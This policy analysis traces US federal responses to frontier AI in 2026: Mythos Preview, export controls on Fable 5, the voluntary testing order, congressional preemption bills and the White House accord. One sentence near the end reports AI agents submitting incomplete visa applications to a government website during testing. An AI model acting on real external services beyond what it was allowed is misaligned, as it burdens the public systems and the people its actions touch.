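Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its ability to find security flaws alarmed people who had not been much involved in AI policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what it could do to banks. He won over Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who helped reopen communication with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Pentagon had been in a dispute with the company for months over military uses of its models.

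The White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Officials said they were worried about security and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both the government and new customers, which Anthropic denied. By early May, according to a New York Times report quoted by Platformer, officials were considering much broader options, including a formal government review of new models before release, possibly similar to one that Britain was developing.

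Trump revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term, but Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to let the Commerce Department's CAISI examine their models early. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

Some officials talked about going further and requiring a licence before release, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines. *Out of Control's An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to remarks by the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett, warned about the harm caused by slow drug approval. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, then took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The article cites estimates that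 delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. This is a good argument against slow licensing, but it leaves out the harm that unsafe drugs do when a regulator approves them too easily. It is also much weaker against a review that takes a few weeks.

Trump signed an order on 2 June that asked companies to take part voluntarily in tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Officials could also choose "trusted partners", who would use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure. According to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs* (2026), the White House said that the order should not be read as creating a mandatory "licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement".

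Sacks had helped to weaken the order. He had announced in March that he was no longer AI czar, and had moved to a council that advises the president on science and technology. But The Spokesman-Review reports that he persuaded Trump to put off signing the order, arguing that a voluntary system might in practice come to require the government's permission. The delay lasted weeks, and the review period went from 90 days to 30. Sacks's objection was about the government's power over companies, so it would apply however fast AI was improving.

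### Control without a law

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration imposed export controls on Fable 5, a new Anthropic model in the same class as Mythos, and prohibited the company from letting foreign nationals use it. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that Anthropic also had to suspend Mythos 5, and that the White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI agreed to release in stages.

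| When (2026) | What the government did | Legal basis | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos Preview | No specific authority | Yes, at the risk of worse relations |
| May | Arranged early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary agreements | Yes |
| 2 June | Set up cyber tests before release | Executive order asking for voluntary cooperation | Yes |
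| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 | Export controls | No |
| Late June | Asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6 | A request | In principle |

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, left open whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough to justify the decision. He complained that the government seemed to have been caught by surprise and had used powers not designed for AI models, on doubtful legal grounds and without due process for Anthropic. Transformer had made a similar point in the spring about the request over Mythos Preview, when the White House had no stated threshold for intervening. It quoted Ball, who called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

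People with different views on how strict the rules should be shared this criticism. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios he supported clear regulation but found it "hard to build when there's a moving target". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." Platformer reported fears that officials might block models whose answers they considered "woke", or use their power to extract favours from companies. Sacks had warned about the same combination of state and corporate power in August 2025, and the lack of a law limiting what officials could ask for made that risk more plausible.

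The slowdown argument depended on governments noticing in time to pass laws if AI became dangerous. Mythos was a fair test of this. Officials noticed within weeks and acted before any catastrophe, which counts in the argument's favour. However, they acted without a new law, and Congress still hadn't passed one by early December, about eight months after Anthropic's announcement. Mythos also challenged the assumption that frontier models posed no serious danger without a rapid takeoff, since officials were worried about the model's hacking ability.

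### What Sacks and Krishnan said next

Sacks publicly opposed the June 2026 restrictions. He wrote on X that Trump had chosen a "pro-innovation" strategy for the AI race a year earlier, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." He didn't claim that AI had slowed down. By his dating, the strategy was also in place before OpenAI released GPT-5, which is evidence against the idea that the model changed his policy.

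Some evidence supported him. According to Axios, two security evaluations had found that Chinese AI systems were already as good as the best American models at cybersecurity. If so, delaying an American model would keep the capability from fewer attackers than officials hoped, and would lose American companies customers. A short delay could still be worthwhile if software makers used it to fix flaws, but the government would have to be sure that they did.

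Krishnan announced his departure on 6 June, four days after Trump signed the order. He gave no reason, according to Deccan Herald's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*, but said he planned to work on "some of the large challenges facing America" on AI. Axios wrote that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council would continue Krishnan's and Sacks's approach. It would therefore be wrong to treat their departures as a purge of sceptics, especially as Sacks left his post before Anthropic announced Mythos.

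In a Financial Times interview published on 3 July, Krishnan said, "There will not be an FDA for AI." PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) quotes his explanation that a central agency would slow progress by making companies hire "a team of lawyers" before they could release a model. He said that was "never, never going to happen under President Trump" and that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

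Only weeks before, the administration had forced Anthropic to pull a model and held up one of OpenAI's. Krishnan could reply that a few emergency decisions burden companies less than a permanent agency that examines every model, and for most companies that may usually be true. But an agency has to publish its criteria, and companies can appeal its decisions, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate with Lutnick to get Mythos back online for a limited group of users. Officials who decide who gets a powerful model first are also picking winners.

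### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered Congress an alternative on 4 June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was a 269-page discussion draft, circulated for comment before a bill is introduced. Obernolte had supported the failed moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her. Another Democrat, Sam Liccardo, had withdrawn his support in April, suggesting that the federal safety standards were too weak to justify overriding the states.

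Obernolte, a long-standing supporter of preemption, gave AI's fast progress as a reason for federal rules, which is almost the reverse of the slowdown argument. He said that AI was "advancing rapidly" and that Congress therefore had to regulate it carefully and with bipartisan support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

In exchange for preemption, the draft included stronger requirements than the states had imposed. Frontier companies would have to publish safety frameworks and information about each model, and report serious incidents, much as they do in California. The Commerce Department could also set a "minimum quality" for those documents. Bullock thinks this power would matter because xAI complies with California's law with a framework that describes its safety measures only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand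 more.

Under the federal draft, CAISI would get $100 million a year and become a regulator. It would license independent organisations to audit companies, and could revoke their licences and set rules on conflicts of interest. In Illinois, a company chooses and pays its own auditor under vague standards, so auditors may end up competing to be the least demanding. The federal draft would let CAISI punish a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it didn't clearly require the company to fix what the auditor found. Bullock also criticised the draft's whistleblower protection, which covered people who reported a breach of federal law but not those who reported a legal but dangerous project.

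The most disputed part was preemption. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development included training a model and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. General laws, such as consumer protection laws, would still apply. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to replace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and to reach two other California laws, on disclosing training data and on watermarking AI content. Bullock thought courts would probably read the draft more broadly than supporters hoped. He would have accepted a straight swap of state frontier laws for stronger federal ones, but he opposed the draft as written.

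Fiefia told a conference that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 35-fold in three years, and if it doubles every four months, about 500-fold. Three years would matter little if AI had stopped improving in August 2025. Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but leave states free to respond to fraud, deepfakes and dangers to children. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, answered that conflicting state rules would hurt small businesses most.

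The draft has since been split into separate bills, and 11 of them, carrying most of the package, cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations. Its preemption clause is narrower than the draft's and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor. Liccardo, who was now urging colleagues to pass Obernolte's legislation, said the argument he heard against safety rules was competition with China.

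Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a floor, so that state laws would survive if they protected people better than the federal law. Someone would have to decide which state laws qualified, and companies would still face different rules in different states. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Sacks had dismissed fears of that kind of self-improvement as a discredited story in August 2025.

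### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

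The accord describes four layers of control for each company. Managers monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and a committee of the board receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord doesn't specify what the auditor must test, contains no penalties, and assigns no agency to supervise compliance.

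A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks was more critical in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies said they "believe" each of them "should" have these controls, which is too weak a promise to break. They used the firmer word "will" when they promised to meet regularly to discuss standards. Even so, all six endorsed outside audits, which California and New York had dropped from their bills under pressure. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they also agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Legislators who want mandatory audits can now cite these statements by the companies' leaders.

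On the same day, Trump ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the White House said the new name captured the "rapidly advancing capabilities of these technologies". A year earlier, Trump's AI czar had mocked the idea of a "godlike superintelligence". The name is mostly branding and doesn't show that officials expected a takeoff, but anyone using it would find it hard to defend light regulation by saying that AI was overhyped.

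Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. It has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter reportedly covers whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government. The report is also supposed to cover the potential consequences of excessive regulation, and Trump has said that regulation should not stifle AI.

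Clayton sounded readier to regulate than the accord suggested. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said on 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He said that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible, even if the AI acted on its own. He explained why the force was considering mandatory incident reports by citing Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Trahan objected that the force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. A future president could indeed abolish it more easily than a law.

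The presidential science council that Sacks leads will carry out the force's study of AI risks, with help from Nobel laureates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. The findings will be a good test of whether he still holds his August 2025 views.

### Whether the argument shaped policy

There is little sign that the slowdown argument directly shaped federal policy. The administration opposed heavy regulation in February 2025, supported a moratorium in June and asked for a preemptive federal framework in July, all before GPT-5's release. Afterwards it pursued the same aims through the December order, the March framework and pressure on Republican states. The strongest evidence of influence is an August 2025 Financial Times report that suspicions of a slowdown were affecting trade and technology policy. The report can't show how policy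 would have differed if GPT-5 had impressed officials more.

After the AI model Mythos frightened senior officials, they proposed reviews that the administration had rejected for more than a year, and within two months they had taken another model off the market. Officials' beliefs about AI's abilities can therefore change policy quickly. A startling GPT-5 might have had the same effect in 2025, so its lukewarm reception may have delayed federal action. But the model itself would have caused that delay, even without Sacks's theory about takeoff.

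The slowdown argument served mainly to justify a policy the administration had already chosen. Sacks used it this way on his podcast when he told listeners that fantasies about AGI had produced the state bills. Among the administration's justifications, it was a minor one. When officials and their lawyers argued against particular state laws, they talked about conflicting rules and American leadership.

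The third possibility, that officials abandoned the argument when capabilities changed, is only partly right. Bessent and Wiles took AI's dangers more seriously after Mythos, but neither had been known for making the slowdown argument. Sacks and Krishnan stopped relying on it, and Krishnan told an interviewer in July 2026 that "we are riding this exponent". Yet they opposed licensing as firmly as before, now mainly because of China. Trump's September accord was also voluntary, even though the White House was by then advertising how quickly AI was advancing. This opposition to binding rules outlasted the claim that AI was slowing down, so it probably never depended on that claim.
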